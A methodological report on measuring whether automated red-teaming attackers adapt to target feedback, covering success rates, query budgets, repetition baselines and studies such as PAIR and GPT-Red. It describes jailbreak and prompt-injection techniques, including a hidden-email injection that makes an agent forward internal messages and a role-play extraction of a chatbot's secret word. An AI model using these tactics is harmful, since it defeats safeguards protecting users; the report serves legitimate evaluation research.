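# How to measure whether an automated red-teaming model adapts its attacks

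## What is an automated red-teaming model?

An automated red-teaming model is a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, that attacks another AI system to find its weaknesses. The term "red teaming" comes from the military. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the practice to US simulations in the 1960s that were used to anticipate Soviet threats. AI developers use the term more broadly. *STAR* (2024), which proposes a method for red teaming language models, follows the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in defining it as structured probing of an AI system for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. According to *Red teaming*, OpenAI's guidance for developers, red teaming probes how a system behaves when the input is hostile, abusive or unexpected, whereas ordinary evaluations measure whether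 it behaves as intended.

Much of this work consists of two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a message or series of messages that gets a model to produce content its developer meant it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material, such as a web page or an email, that the model will read while working for someone else. In an example from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, an attacker sends an email whose hidden text asks for the last month of internal messages. The user asks an agent (a model that can act through tools, here an email account) to summarise the inbox. The agent reads the hidden text and, if the attack works, forwards the messages as though the user had asked it to.

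For years, people mostly looked for such weaknesses by hand. Anthropic released 38,961 attacks from its human red-teamers along with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). But manual work is slow and expensive. In *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) write that it requires skilled staff and long planning, produces inconsistent results and misses lines of attack that nobody thinks of. They add that a major revision of the target calls for a new round of testing. Developers also want attacks as training material. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which introduces an attacker of that name, says that human exercises yield good examples but not the volume and variety that a model needs to learn resistance.

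### The loop and the fixed list

An automated red-teaming exercise has three roles. The attacker, a language model or a system built on one, writes the attacks. The target is the model or agent under attack. The judge decides whether an attack succeeded, or scores how close it came. A judge may be a person, a simple program that searches the reply for certain phrases, or another language model. Some testers use several judges at once. For example, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) counted an attack as successful only when at least four of five judge models agreed that it had succeeded.

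*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) represents the judge as a function *J*(*R*; *P*) that returns 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. *R* is the target's reply, and *P* is the original harmful request, not the disguised message that the attacker sent. An attacker that waters down its request until the target gives a harmless answer therefore scores 0, provided the judge is accurate.

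A scenario consists of one attack goal, one target and one setting. For example, suppose a public library runs a chatbot whose instructions contain a code word, "heron", and forbid the chatbot to reveal it. The attacker's goal is to obtain the word, and the judge scores each reply from 0 to 10.

The attacker first asks for the code word directly. The target refuses, saying that only staff may have it. The judge scores this 1, since the reply confirms that a code word exists. The attacker receives the reply and the score, then sends a message claiming to be from a librarian, an appeal to authority based on the target's remark about staff. The target replies that it cannot check who is writing, but reveals that the word is the name of a bird. The judge scores this 5. The attacker drops the librarian claim and proposes a guessing game about birds, a form of role play. The target reveals the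 word in its reply, the judge scores this 10, and the scenario ends.

Target feedback is what the attacker learns from an attempt, whether from the target's reply, its actions or the judge's score. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, describe the same cycle in four steps. The attacker generates a prompt, the target responds, the judge scores the pair, and after a failure the prompt, response and score go back to the attacker, which writes a new prompt. In their design, only the attacker can build on earlier attempts, because it keeps the whole history while the target answers each prompt with no memory of previous ones.

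A fixed list of prompts could also be used in the library scenario. Somebody writes three messages in advance: a plain request, a claim to be a librarian and a guessing game about birds. A program sends them in that order, and the judge scores the replies 1, 5 and 10, as before. The target's remark about staff and its slip about the bird don't affect the later messages, because the program already had them. The third message succeeds because its writer happened to choose a game about birds.

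The two transcripts could match word for word, even though the attackers would have reacted differently to a different reply. If the target had revealed that the code word was a colour, the next prompt from the list would still have been the game about birds, while an attacker that adapts would have sent something else.

### How testers count successes

The usual measure of an attacker is its attack success rate, the share of scenarios in which it succeeds, given a stated number of attempts and a stated judge. The query budget is the number of times the attacker may query the target in one scenario.

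The name "attack success rate" is misleading, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, because it suggests the fraction of attacks that succeed, while researchers usually report the fraction of goals that the attacker meets. If an attacker makes ten attempts at each of 20 scenarios and succeeds exactly once in 12 of them, it has met 12 of 20 goals, a rate of 60%, but only 12 of its 200 attempts have succeeded, a rate of 6%. Usage varies. Srivastava and colleagues define the rate over individual prompts, and OpenAI reports GPT‑Red's results partly by scenario and partly by attempt. Rates below are per scenario unless otherwise stated.

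When success means that at least one attempt worked, the success rate depends on the query budget, which is the number of attempts allowed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan that tested strong prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model. The injections got through the model's defences 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Developers and critics could therefore quote very different success rates for the same model without being wrong.

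Comparisons between attackers can mislead in the same way. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods on Llama 2, an open model from Meta, in which one method scored 89% and the other 31%. The higher-scoring method drew 392 responses from the target for each goal, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. The other method spent its effort on refining a prompt, and the judge saw only one response to it. A target with a 1% chance of complying on any one response will comply at least once in 392 independent tries about 98% of the time. The higher-scoring method may well be better, but these two scores are not enough to establish that.

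A stated query budget doesn't show how much of it the attacker could use to revise its attacks. Chao and colleagues allowed at most 90 queries per goal, but divided them into 30 parallel conversations of three attempts each. Each conversation therefore allowed at most two revisions, and most of the budget went to running many conversations rather than longer ones.

### From generated questions to trained attackers

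Researchers began using language models to red-team other language models in 2022. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used DeepMind's large language model Gopher as the attacker and a chatbot built on the same model as the target. They prompted the attacker to continue a list of questions one might ask someone, and collected half a million distinct questions without a person having to write them. The judge was a classifier, a smaller model trained to recognise offensive text. It flagged 18,444 of the chatbot's replies, or 3.7%, as offensive.

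To raise that rate, they then put questions that had worked into the attacker's prompt as examples, trained the attacker further on such questions, and finally used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the attacker when the classifier found the chatbot's reply offensive. The most aggressive version drew an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, but its questions had become repetitive, with 78% containing the word "invisible". Most of those were variations on what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. The classifier's verdicts therefore shaped later questions in these experiments, but the attacker wrote each question without reading the chatbot's previous answer and did not pursue one goal across several attempts.

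In 2023, researchers introduced attackers that revise a prompt based on feedback. Chao and colleagues built one called PAIR, and *Tree of Attacks* (2023) described another, which explores several branches of revisions and prunes some as it goes. With each new prompt, the *Tree of Attacks* attacker writes a few sentences that interpret the target's last response and explain how the prompt should change. These sentences make the attacker appear to learn from experience, but the next prompt may not depend on them, since a model can write a plausible explanation for a change it would have made anyway.

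More recent attackers combine the loop with heavier training. The 2022 experiments already used reinforcement learning, but developers now apply it on a much larger scale and try to prevent the monotony. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes an attacker trained to produce attacks that are both varied and successful. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker, a target and a judge in turn, so that each improves against the others, and penalises the attacker for attacks that resemble its earlier successful ones. Over 16 rounds, the largest attacker's success rate against Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rose from about 22% to 68%.

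That rise shows that training changed the attacker, which is adaptation in one sense. During the test, though, this attacker receives a harmful request, rewrites it once and sends it, so it has no second attempt in which to use the target's reply. GPT‑Red, which OpenAI also trained by reinforcement learning, sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again. An attacker can be much stronger after training and still do the same thing on its tenth attempt as on its first. This report is about adaptation within a scenario, after training has ended.

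Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, present an agent from their company, Dreadnode. A human operator states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent chooses among more than 45 attack methods and 450 ways of transforming a prompt, runs the attacks and writes up the findings. The operator can step in at any point to ask for a different method, or for more effort where an attack partly worked, so some of the adaptation an evaluator sees may come from the operator rather than the agent.

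Any system that makes repeated attempts can fail nine times and then succeed, whether or not it learned from the failures. The Gray Swan figures illustrate this. An attacker that cannot learn and has a constant 4.7% chance on every attempt would succeed within ten attempts about 38% of the time, slightly more often than the 33.6% in the benchmark. Whether the attacker learned matters to a developer. If it did, a fixed list of prompts will miss weaknesses that a persistent adversary would find. If it did not, the developer could have found the same weakness by sending simple prompts repeatedly, probably for less money.

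## Can adaptation be measured without defining intelligence?

A tester can measure whether an attacker adapts without first defining intelligence, even though many definitions of intelligence include the ability to adapt. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, treat flexibility as one of the defining characteristics of intelligence, and Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, writes that intelligence must involve learning and adaptation. But people often measure part of something without a theory of the whole. Chollet compares intelligence with physical fitness, a useful idea that doesn't reduce to any single factor, and a doctor can measure a runner's lung capacity without defining fitness.

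The formal definitions of intelligence are still worth knowing, because a test of adaptation can borrow from them and must avoid their problems.

### Two formal definitions and a substitute

Legg and Hutter start from an informal idea of intelligence as the general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their model, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. They define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

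Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

*V*(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long random string usually has high complexity. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the sum. Legg and Hutter need a weighting of this kind because there are infinitely many environments, and they justify this one by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

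Nobody can compute Υ, because that requires finding the shortest program that prints a string, and there is no general way to determine which shorter candidates eventually print it and which run forever. Legg and Hutter acknowledge this and present Υ as a definition, not a practical test. They suggest replacing *K* with a measure of complexity that also counts running time. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward. The weighting is also disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

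Even if Υ were computable, a tester could not use it to determine whether an attacker adapts to a particular target. Legg and Hutter give the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which has very low universal intelligence because it can only play chess. Similarly, an attacker could respond skilfully to a chatbot's refusals but be useless at everything else, and a model with broad abilities could ignore every reply it gets in a red-teaming exercise.

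Chollet's definition comes closer to what a tester wants. He argues that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, since developers can buy as much of it as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. For each task in a chosen range, the measure is roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

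Priors are the relevant information the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty reflects how far the final solution has to go beyond what worked in training. The full formula averages this quantity over the tasks, giving more valuable tasks more weight.

The idea of controlling for what a system already knows applies directly to attackers, which may have seen many attack strategies in training. Researchers could only approximate Chollet's formula, though, because he also builds its terms from the lengths of shortest programs, which can't be computed exactly in general. He does not present his definition of intelligence as the only correct one, and researchers still disagree about how to define it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions of artificial general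 intelligence, warns that Chollet's approach could end up measuring aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle.

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) avoids this kind of dispute by replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. Turing rejected settling the original question by studying how people use the words "machine" and "think", since that would turn it into an opinion poll. In the game, a man and a woman exchange typed messages with an interrogator in another room, who tries to work out which is which while the man tries to cause a mistake. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place, which anyone with a suitable machine can test by playing the game.

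Turing made two concessions that also apply to a test of adaptation. He admitted that the original question could not be dropped entirely, because people would disagree about whether the game was a fair substitute. He also accepted that a machine might do something that should be called thinking but differs from what a person does, and lose for that reason. A tester who replaces "does it adapt?" with a behavioural test should therefore expect to defend the replacement, and should be more cautious about drawing conclusions from a failure than from a pass.

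### From a vague idea to a measured quantity

Legg and Hutter are wary of defining a concept by a test. They point out that if mathematicians called a sequence random whenever it passed a particular set of tests, somebody could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. They would rather keep a strong definition and accept that tests of it are imperfect. This is a good reason to distinguish a concept from its test, but a less persuasive reason to wait for a complete theory before measuring a concept. Social scientists have measured contested concepts such as democracy and ideology for decades by making that distinction.

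The political scientists Adcock and Collier, in *Measurement Validity* (2001), distinguished disputes about concepts from problems of measurement. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply a version of that framework to generative AI. Their version has four levels. The background concept is everything people mean by a term. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, which ties the term to something observable. Measurement instruments are the procedures that produce the numbers, and the measurements are the numbers themselves.

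Wallach and colleagues use the example of text that demeans social groups. People mean many things by "demeaning", so researchers first choose a definition and which groups to consider. They then list observable patterns, such as comparing a group to an animal, and decide to add up the occurrences. They write guidelines for human annotators only after making these choices, then apply them to a sample of a system's outputs. Finally, they check whether the results are valid, for instance by asking a colleague whether the list leaves out common slurs.

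Adaptation is as broad a concept as intelligence. People may call an attacker adaptive because it varies its messages, persists after a refusal, improves with practice or went through a long course of training. A tester has to pick one meaning and say what would count as evidence of it. The tester would then run the attacker with and without feedback, within a query budget, and use a judge to determine the difference between the two success rates.

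Keeping the levels apart makes it easier to see where people disagree. Someone who thinks an attacker adapts even when its changes do no good objects to the definition, while someone who thinks the judge has miscounted objects to the instrument, and a better judge might satisfy them. Chouldechova and colleagues add that a definition can be precise and still useless. For example, one could define undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". Defining adaptation as any difference between the attacker's first and second messages would be equally bad, because a fixed list of prompts would count as adaptive.

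### A working definition in two parts

Legg and Hutter describe a small game that contains most of what a better definition needs. In each round somebody tosses two coins, and a player guesses how many heads will come up. With fair coins the best guess is always one, which is right half the time. If each coin instead lands heads 90% of the time, a player who always guesses one will be right in only 18% of rounds, while a player who keeps count will notice the bias, switch to two, and from then on be right in 81%. The second player does better because its guesses depend on earlier results.

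An attacker adapts, in the sense used here, if it meets two conditions:

1. Its next move depends on target feedback.
2. That dependence raises its attack success rate at a fixed query budget.

The first condition concerns cause and effect. Let *h* be the messages that the attacker has sent so far, and let *f* and *f*′ be two different pieces of feedback that it could receive. The attacker's next message *m* depends on feedback if

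*P*(*m* | *h*, *f*) ≠ *P*(*m* | *h*, *f*′)

for at least some messages and some feedback. In words, if the tester changes the reply or the score and leaves everything else alone, the probabilities of the attacker's possible next messages change.

Reading transcripts cannot establish whether an attacker adapts, since a fixed list of attacks can produce the same transcripts. *Intervention*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, describes the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal reasoning. Association is about which things tend to occur together, such as refusals and changes of strategy. Intervention is about what happens when somebody deliberately changes one thing, which is the level the first condition requires. A counterfactual is about a single case, such as whether this attacker, in this run, would have sent something else if the target had replied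 differently. That is harder to answer because language models choose their words partly at random, so two runs can diverge even with identical feedback. The tester therefore compares many runs under each kind of feedback.

The second condition gives a number, the gain from adaptation:

*G*(*B*) = *S*(feedback, *B*) − *S*(repetition, *B*)

*S*(feedback, *B*) is the attack success rate when the attacker receives feedback and has a query budget of *B*. *S*(repetition, *B*) is the repetition baseline, the success rate from independent attempts without feedback at the same budget. Suppose an attacker has ten queries for each of 100 library chatbots like the one described earlier. It obtains the code word from 52 of them with feedback and from 38 with ten independent attempts at each, so the gain is 14 percentage points.

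The result should include the query budget because the gain depends on it. An attacker with only one query has no earlier feedback to use, so the gain is zero. With thousands of queries, repeated independent attempts will eventually succeed wherever a single attempt has any real chance, and the gain may shrink again. A test at one budget can easily miss an ability to adapt that would show up at another.

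Neither condition is enough alone. An attacker that apologises whenever the target refuses, then repeats its request, meets the first condition without becoming more successful. The gain can also be positive without any use of feedback. An attacker that has a record of its own messages can avoid repeating itself, which may beat independent attempts even without seeing the target's replies.

Researchers already run comparisons of this kind, although they don't always remove all the feedback. *CoER* (2026) reports that a trained attacker limited to three injections lost 9.18 percentage points when it received no feedback or history. *ANGLER* (2026) tests an attacker against agents that browse the web, and gives every version of it the same schedule of 100 attempts on each of nine websites. The full attacker had a success rate of 14.6%, compared with 11.3% for a version without feedback from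 experience. That version still used a bandit algorithm, which favours options that have produced good results so far. The 3.3-point difference therefore measures the loss of one source of feedback, and removing all feedback might have lowered the success rate further.

### How the gain differs from the adaptivity gap

Mathematicians who study decisions under uncertainty have a measure with a similar name. *Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem* (Dean, Goemans and Vondrák, 2008) describes someone packing items into a bag of limited capacity. The packer knows each item's value but learns its exact size only when putting it in. Packing stops when an item doesn't fit, and that item earns nothing. A nonadaptive policy fixes the order of the items in advance, while an adaptive policy can choose the next item based on how much room remains.

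In one of the paper's examples, the bag has a capacity of 1 and there are three items, each worth 1. Item 1 has a size of 0.2 or 0.6 with equal probability, item 2 always has a size of 0.8, and item 3 has a size of 0.4 or 0.9 with equal probability. The best fixed order is 1, 2, 3, which has an expected value of 1.5 because item 2 fits only if item 1 is small. An adaptive packer also starts with item 1, but tries item 2 only if item 1 was small. Otherwise it tries item 3, which fits half the time. This raises the expected value to 1.75, which is 7/6 of the value for the fixed order.

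The adaptivity gap is the largest such ratio that any instance of the problem can produce:

adaptivity gap = sup ADAPT(*I*) ÷ NONADAPT(*I*)

ADAPT(*I*) is the expected value of the best adaptive policy for instance *I*, and NONADAPT(*I*) is the expected value of the best fixed order. Dean and colleagues prove that the gap for this problem is at most four. Later work cited in *Stochastic Knapsack* (2026) studies the same kind of gap in problems such as route planning and the spread of influence through networks.

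The adaptivity gap describes what the best possible policies could achieve in the worst case, whereas the gain from adaptation describes what one attacker did on one set of scenarios. The best adaptive policy can never do worse than the best fixed order, because a fixed order is an adaptive policy that ignores what it observes. But a real attacker may mistake a vague reply for progress and spend the rest of its budget on a hopeless approach, in which case its gain is negative.

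A small gain in this comparison is ambiguous. The attacker may have made poor use of informative replies, or the replies may have contained nothing that even a perfect attacker could have used. We could tell which if we knew the best adaptive and nonadaptive policies, but nobody knows how to find them for attacks on a large language model. The best fixed list is also harder to beat than repetition. Against the library chatbot, for example, it might open with the guessing game.

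### Three timescales

An attacker can change in response to feedback over three periods, and the same word covers all of them.

Within a conversation, the attacker reads each reply before writing its next message, and the target also retains the exchange. Between attempts, the target starts over with no record of earlier ones, while the attacker keeps a record of them, as the attacker built by Chao and colleagues does. During training, the developer changes the attacker's parameters, so it behaves differently from the start of every later scenario.

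*Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) uses separate symbols for the history that the attacker can see before each turn of a conversation and the feedback from its previous attempts. The distinction matters because a long conversation can affect the target whether or not the attacker uses the feedback. A scripted series of increasingly specific questions might succeed even if each question would fail on its own. If a tester compares a ten-turn conversation with ten separate one-turn attempts, the difference combines the effects of build-up and feedback. A scripted conversation of the same length would help to separate the two effects.

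What an attacker learns on one timescale can become prior knowledge on another. *SIR* (2026) describes an attacker that extracts lessons from its failed attempts against agents that operate a computer. It compares versions with and without these lessons, at ten rounds each. It also freezes lessons learned against Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, and adds them to the basic attacker without further feedback. The attacker is adapting while it collects the lessons, but once they are frozen, they work like any other advice in its instructions. *Agent Hacks Agents* also freezes what the attacker has learned, then allows one attack on each new case. That is a sensible test of whether the lessons are reusable, but not of adaptation within a scenario.

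Since only changes within a scenario count here, a tester should clear the attacker's memory before each new scenario, or state that it carried over. If memory carries over, the attacker may do better on the fiftieth scenario because of the first 49, and the result will depend on the order of the scenarios.

### Objections to the definition

A thermostat would pass this test of adaptation, because it switches the heating on or off according to the temperature and keeps a room closer to the desired temperature than a heater on a timer would. Legg and Hutter remark that their model of agent and environment, with the parts renamed, also describes the controllers engineers use to regulate machines. So a positive gain is no evidence of intelligence. An attacker could achieve one with a single rule, such as claiming to be whoever the target says may have the information, though a developer would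 still have reason to care about such an attacker.

However, the gain does not show how sophisticated the adaptation is. Legg and Hutter imagine an environment that rewards an agent only for doing the opposite of what it did last time. An agent that only records which action has earned the most reward will never exploit this, but one that also remembers its previous action can. To tell a simple attacker from a more sophisticated one, a tester likewise needs scenarios in which the simple rule fails, such as one where the chatbot mentions staff to everyone as a decoy.

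Another objection is that an attacker has nothing to adapt to if it succeeds immediately. If it meets 95% of its goals by repetition, its gain cannot exceed five percentage points, however well it can use feedback. Chollet's measure has the same property by design, since a system scores poorly if it can already do the task. In the coin game, a player who knew about the bias would guess two from the first round and learn nothing useful by counting. The gain is also zero when the target never gives way, because the attacker fails both with and without feedback. A gain near zero is therefore weak evidence that an attacker cannot adapt, unless the scenarios left it room to improve.

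This also makes it risky to rank attackers by gain. Suppose feedback raises one attacker's success rate from 20% to 50% and another's from 80% to 90%. The first has the larger gain, 30 points compared with 10. But of the scenarios where repetition without feedback would have failed, feedback let the first attacker succeed in 37.5% and the second in 50%, so the order reverses on that measure. The second attacker is also more dangerous. A developer could even inflate the gain by making an attacker perform worse without feedback. Reporting both success rates, not only the difference, avoids most of these problems.

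Finally, a gain on one set of scenarios may not carry over to another. Stanford AIMS Lab distinguishes several ways a test can differ from the setting people care about. One is covariate shift, in which the mix of cases changes but behaviour in each kind of case stays the same. Suppose an attacker gains 20 points against chatbots that explain their refusals and 2 points against those that use a stock phrase. If 80% of the chatbots in the test explain their refusals, the overall gain is 16.4 points. If only 20% of the chatbots in actual use do, the overall gain there is 5.6 points. A tester who has measured the two groups separately can calculate the second figure from the original test results.

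In concept drift, behaviour changes, and reweighting the old results cannot correct for that. A developer who retrains a chatbot to stop explaining its refusals, for example, may remove the feedback that the attacker relied on. Wallach and colleagues hold that researchers must re-examine an instrument's validity whenever they use it in a new context. Researchers who claim that an attacker adapts should therefore state the targets, the type of feedback and the query budget, and should test again on each new version of the target.

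## Does adapting work better than simply trying again?

Adapting sometimes works better than simply trying again, but less reliably than you would expect from transcripts of successful attacks. To measure the difference, a tester has to work out how often repetition alone would have succeeded, a short calculation that is easy to get wrong.

### The repetition baseline

Suppose an attacker has a probability *p* of succeeding on any one attempt in a scenario, and makes *K* attempts. The attempts are independent, meaning that the attacker and the target both start afresh each time. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all *K* fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*. The probability of at least one success is therefore

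1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

If *p* is 5%, the attacker succeeds 40% of the time within ten attempts and 92% of the time within 50.

For a fair comparison, the non-adaptive attempts should differ from the adaptive attacker's only in lacking feedback. The same model should write a new message each time from the same instructions, and the target should keep the same settings, including temperature, which controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. At a temperature of zero, the target gives much the same reply to the same message each time, so resending it achieves little, though a new message may still work. Replaying a fixed list of old attacks is an even weaker baseline, because the target's developer may have trained against them.

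The formula applies to one scenario at a time. Suppose *p* is 0.10 in half the scenarios and 0 in the other half. At least one of ten attempts succeeds in 65% of the first half and none of the second, so the baseline is 33%. Averaging the probabilities first would put 0.05 into the formula and give 40%. Averaging first never gives too low a baseline and usually gives one that is too high, because the formula is concave, meaning that equal increases in *p* add less and less to the result. The error makes adaptation look less useful than it is, and it can grow with the budget. At 100 attempts, the correct baseline is 50%, but averaging first gives 99%.

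*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern. The researchers applied a fixed science-fiction template to 50 harmful requests and sent the resulting prompts to Vicuna, a small open model. The template worked for 32% of the requests with one reply each and for 66% with five. If every request had the same 32% chance of success on each reply, five replies would have given about 85%. Much of the shortfall probably comes from requests on which the template hardly ever works, although chance also plays a part with only 50 requests.

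Two targets can even have the same success rate on single attempts but very different repetition baselines. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled replies from two versions of Llama 2 to 100 harmful requests, 49 times under each of 49 settings. The success rate of a single reply stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from practically no chance to a small one, which can be enough to produce a success over repeated tries.

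### Estimating the baseline from a limited number of attempts

A tester has to estimate *p*. If *M* of *N* independent attempts succeed in a scenario, the obvious estimate of the baseline for a budget of *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *M*/*N*)^*K*. On average, this is too low for any budget above one. For example, if *p* is 0.05 and the tester makes 20 attempts, there is a 36% chance that none succeeds, and the formula then gives a baseline of zero for every budget. Overestimates from lucky samples only partly offset this. For a budget of ten, the formula gives 34% when averaged over all possible outcomes of the 20 attempts, but the true baseline is 40%.

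Researchers who test code-writing models avoid this problem with an estimator called pass@k:

1 − C(*N* − *M*, *K*) ÷ C(*N*, *K*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the share of all sets of *K* recorded attempts that contain only failures. Any *K* recorded attempts are a fair example of *K* independent tries, so the estimate is right on average. For example, if one of 20 recorded attempts succeeded, half of all sets of ten include it, so the estimate for a budget of ten is 50%, while the simpler formula gives 40%. The estimate for a single scenario is still rough, but averaging over many scenarios tends to cancel random errors but not a bias.

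The estimator requires at least as many recorded attempts as the budget, and no other formula can avoid the bias with fewer. To measure what repetition achieves in 120 tries, a tester therefore needs at least 120 independent attempts in each scenario. The same attempts provide the baseline for every smaller budget.

### How much repetition can achieve

The comparison of 89% with 31% described earlier gave one method 392 chances per goal and the other method only one. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest letting the second method submit 392 of the 500 prompts it built along the way. They also tested how well an attacker could do with no method at all. They took 160 requests from a study that compared 17 jailbreaks and sent each one, unaltered, 50 times to Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from 2023. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 replies counted as a success.

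The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% on that model with a similar number of tries, and most had scored below 60%. The judges differed, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. The test also used a high temperature, and the researchers say many of the requests were not really harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model could reasonably answer. The 83% is therefore weak evidence that the model was dangerous, but still good evidence that the 17 jailbreaks needed a better baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues advise anyone who introduces a jailbreak that uses many attempts to show that it beats repeated sampling. The Best-of-N jailbreak, which changes the request at random on each try, is a harder comparison. Researchers also use "best-of-N" for any set of *N* independent attempts of which only the best counts, which is what the term means below.

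Nguyen and colleagues got a less dramatic result at a more ordinary temperature. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak. According to a judge model, none succeeded with one reply, but half succeeded at least once in 100 replies. An informal check by hand put the figure at about 42%. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successes, partly because it accepted incoherent text. More attempts give a judge more chances to make a mistake, so a tester should check the replies judged successful with particular care.

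In *AutoAdv*, Reddy, Zagula and Saban (2025) tested an attacker that rewrites a harmful request, reads the target's reply, and sends a follow-up if the attempt failed. Against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, it succeeded 35% of the time when limited to one turn and 86% of the time when allowed up to five. They attribute this improvement to the adaptive, iterative nature of the exchange. However, if every request had a 35% chance of success on each attempt, five independent attempts would succeed at least once 88% of the time.

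The adaptation may still have helped, because the 88% is an upper limit on the baseline. The attack presumably works better on some requests than on others. At the other extreme, it might always work on 35% of the requests and never on the rest, in which case repetition would leave the baseline at 35%. If the 35% comes from one try per request, the gain from adaptation could be anywhere from about −2 to 51 percentage points. Reddy and colleagues do not say how many tries per request they used to get the 35%, and they report no repetition baseline. Their attacker also reuses what worked on earlier requests, so any gain might come partly from memory of other scenarios.

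The same objection applies to other comparisons of long and short conversations. *MultiBreak* (2026) finds that success rises with the number of turns, but it compares a whole conversation with a single prompt, so the longer conversation gives the target more chances to fail. Not every turn contributes, either. In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) removed one earlier exchange at a time from successful conversations and sampled a new final reply. The attack still succeeded in 52.9% of cases. Some of the failures in the other 47.1% may reflect luck rather than the missing exchange, since a new reply can differ even when the conversation is unchanged.

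In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how much the success of published attacks depends on large budgets by running five multi-turn attacks on four targets under two budgets. Under the larger budget, each attack kept its original design and could have up to 50 exchanges with the target. Under the smaller one, it had at most ten exchanges and could not start again after a failure. The success rates of three attacks fell by 12 to 36 percentage points under the smaller budget, depending on the target, while those of the other two changed by less than eight points. Part of the apparent skill of those three attacks therefore came from extra search.

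### Tests at equal budgets

The most direct evidence against adaptation comes from an appendix to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how Google DeepMind detects requests for help with cyberattacks. To test the detectors, the team built an attacker that had ten turns per request. On each turn it saw its earlier attempts, including whether each had got past the monitoring and whether it had jailbroken the target. An attack had to do both to succeed. A judge also had to find the target's reply at least as harmful as the answer that a model without safety training gave to the original request, so the attacker couldn't win by making the request harmless.

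The researchers ran the attacker 20 times on each of 100 requests, with different random seeds. For each request, they put the fraction of runs that succeeded on the first turn into the repetition formula. They then added up the results across requests and compared them with how often the same runs succeeded with feedback. Repeating the first turn did better than adapting at every budget from two to ten turns.

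This design avoids the main mistakes described above by using the same attacker and the same number of attempts on both sides, and by calculating the baseline request by request. It uses the simpler formula with only 20 runs, which makes the baseline too low on average. That error favours adaptation, but adaptation still did worse. The design compares only totals, so feedback may have helped on some requests and hurt on others.

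The researchers then used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which language models propose and test changes to programs, to optimise the attacker's instructions. The attacker's success rate on a single turn rose from 20% to 26%, but repetition still beat adaptation at every budget above one turn.

In another variant, the attacker also saw three randomly chosen successful and failed attacks from other runs. This version beat repetition, but by a margin that Kramár and colleagues call negligible, and it cost considerably more. I would not count this as a gain, because a baseline that is slightly too low could produce such a small margin by itself, and attacks borrowed from other runs give the attacker the benefit of queries outside its own budget. The researchers returned to a single turn for their main experiments. They point out that their result does not contradict Chao and colleagues, who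 did not compare their attacker with independent repetition.

OpenAI found the opposite in the paper that introduces GPT‑Red. GPT‑Red began as GPT‑5.5, then the company's best model, and learned to attack through self-play, in which it and a varied group of defending models trained against each other. Training rewarded the attacker for valid attacks that succeeded, and the defenders for resisting attacks and finishing the user's original task. It took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning behind the company's recent production models.

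GPT‑Red can also test drafts before it chooses a final attack. It writes a draft to a file, then calls a tool that inserts the draft into the target's task and runs the target. The tool can return a full record of what the target did, signals from judge models, and log-likelihoods, which indicate how probable each piece of text was. GPT‑Red can then edit the file and try again, or write a program that generates many variations. In training, only the final attack earned a reward.

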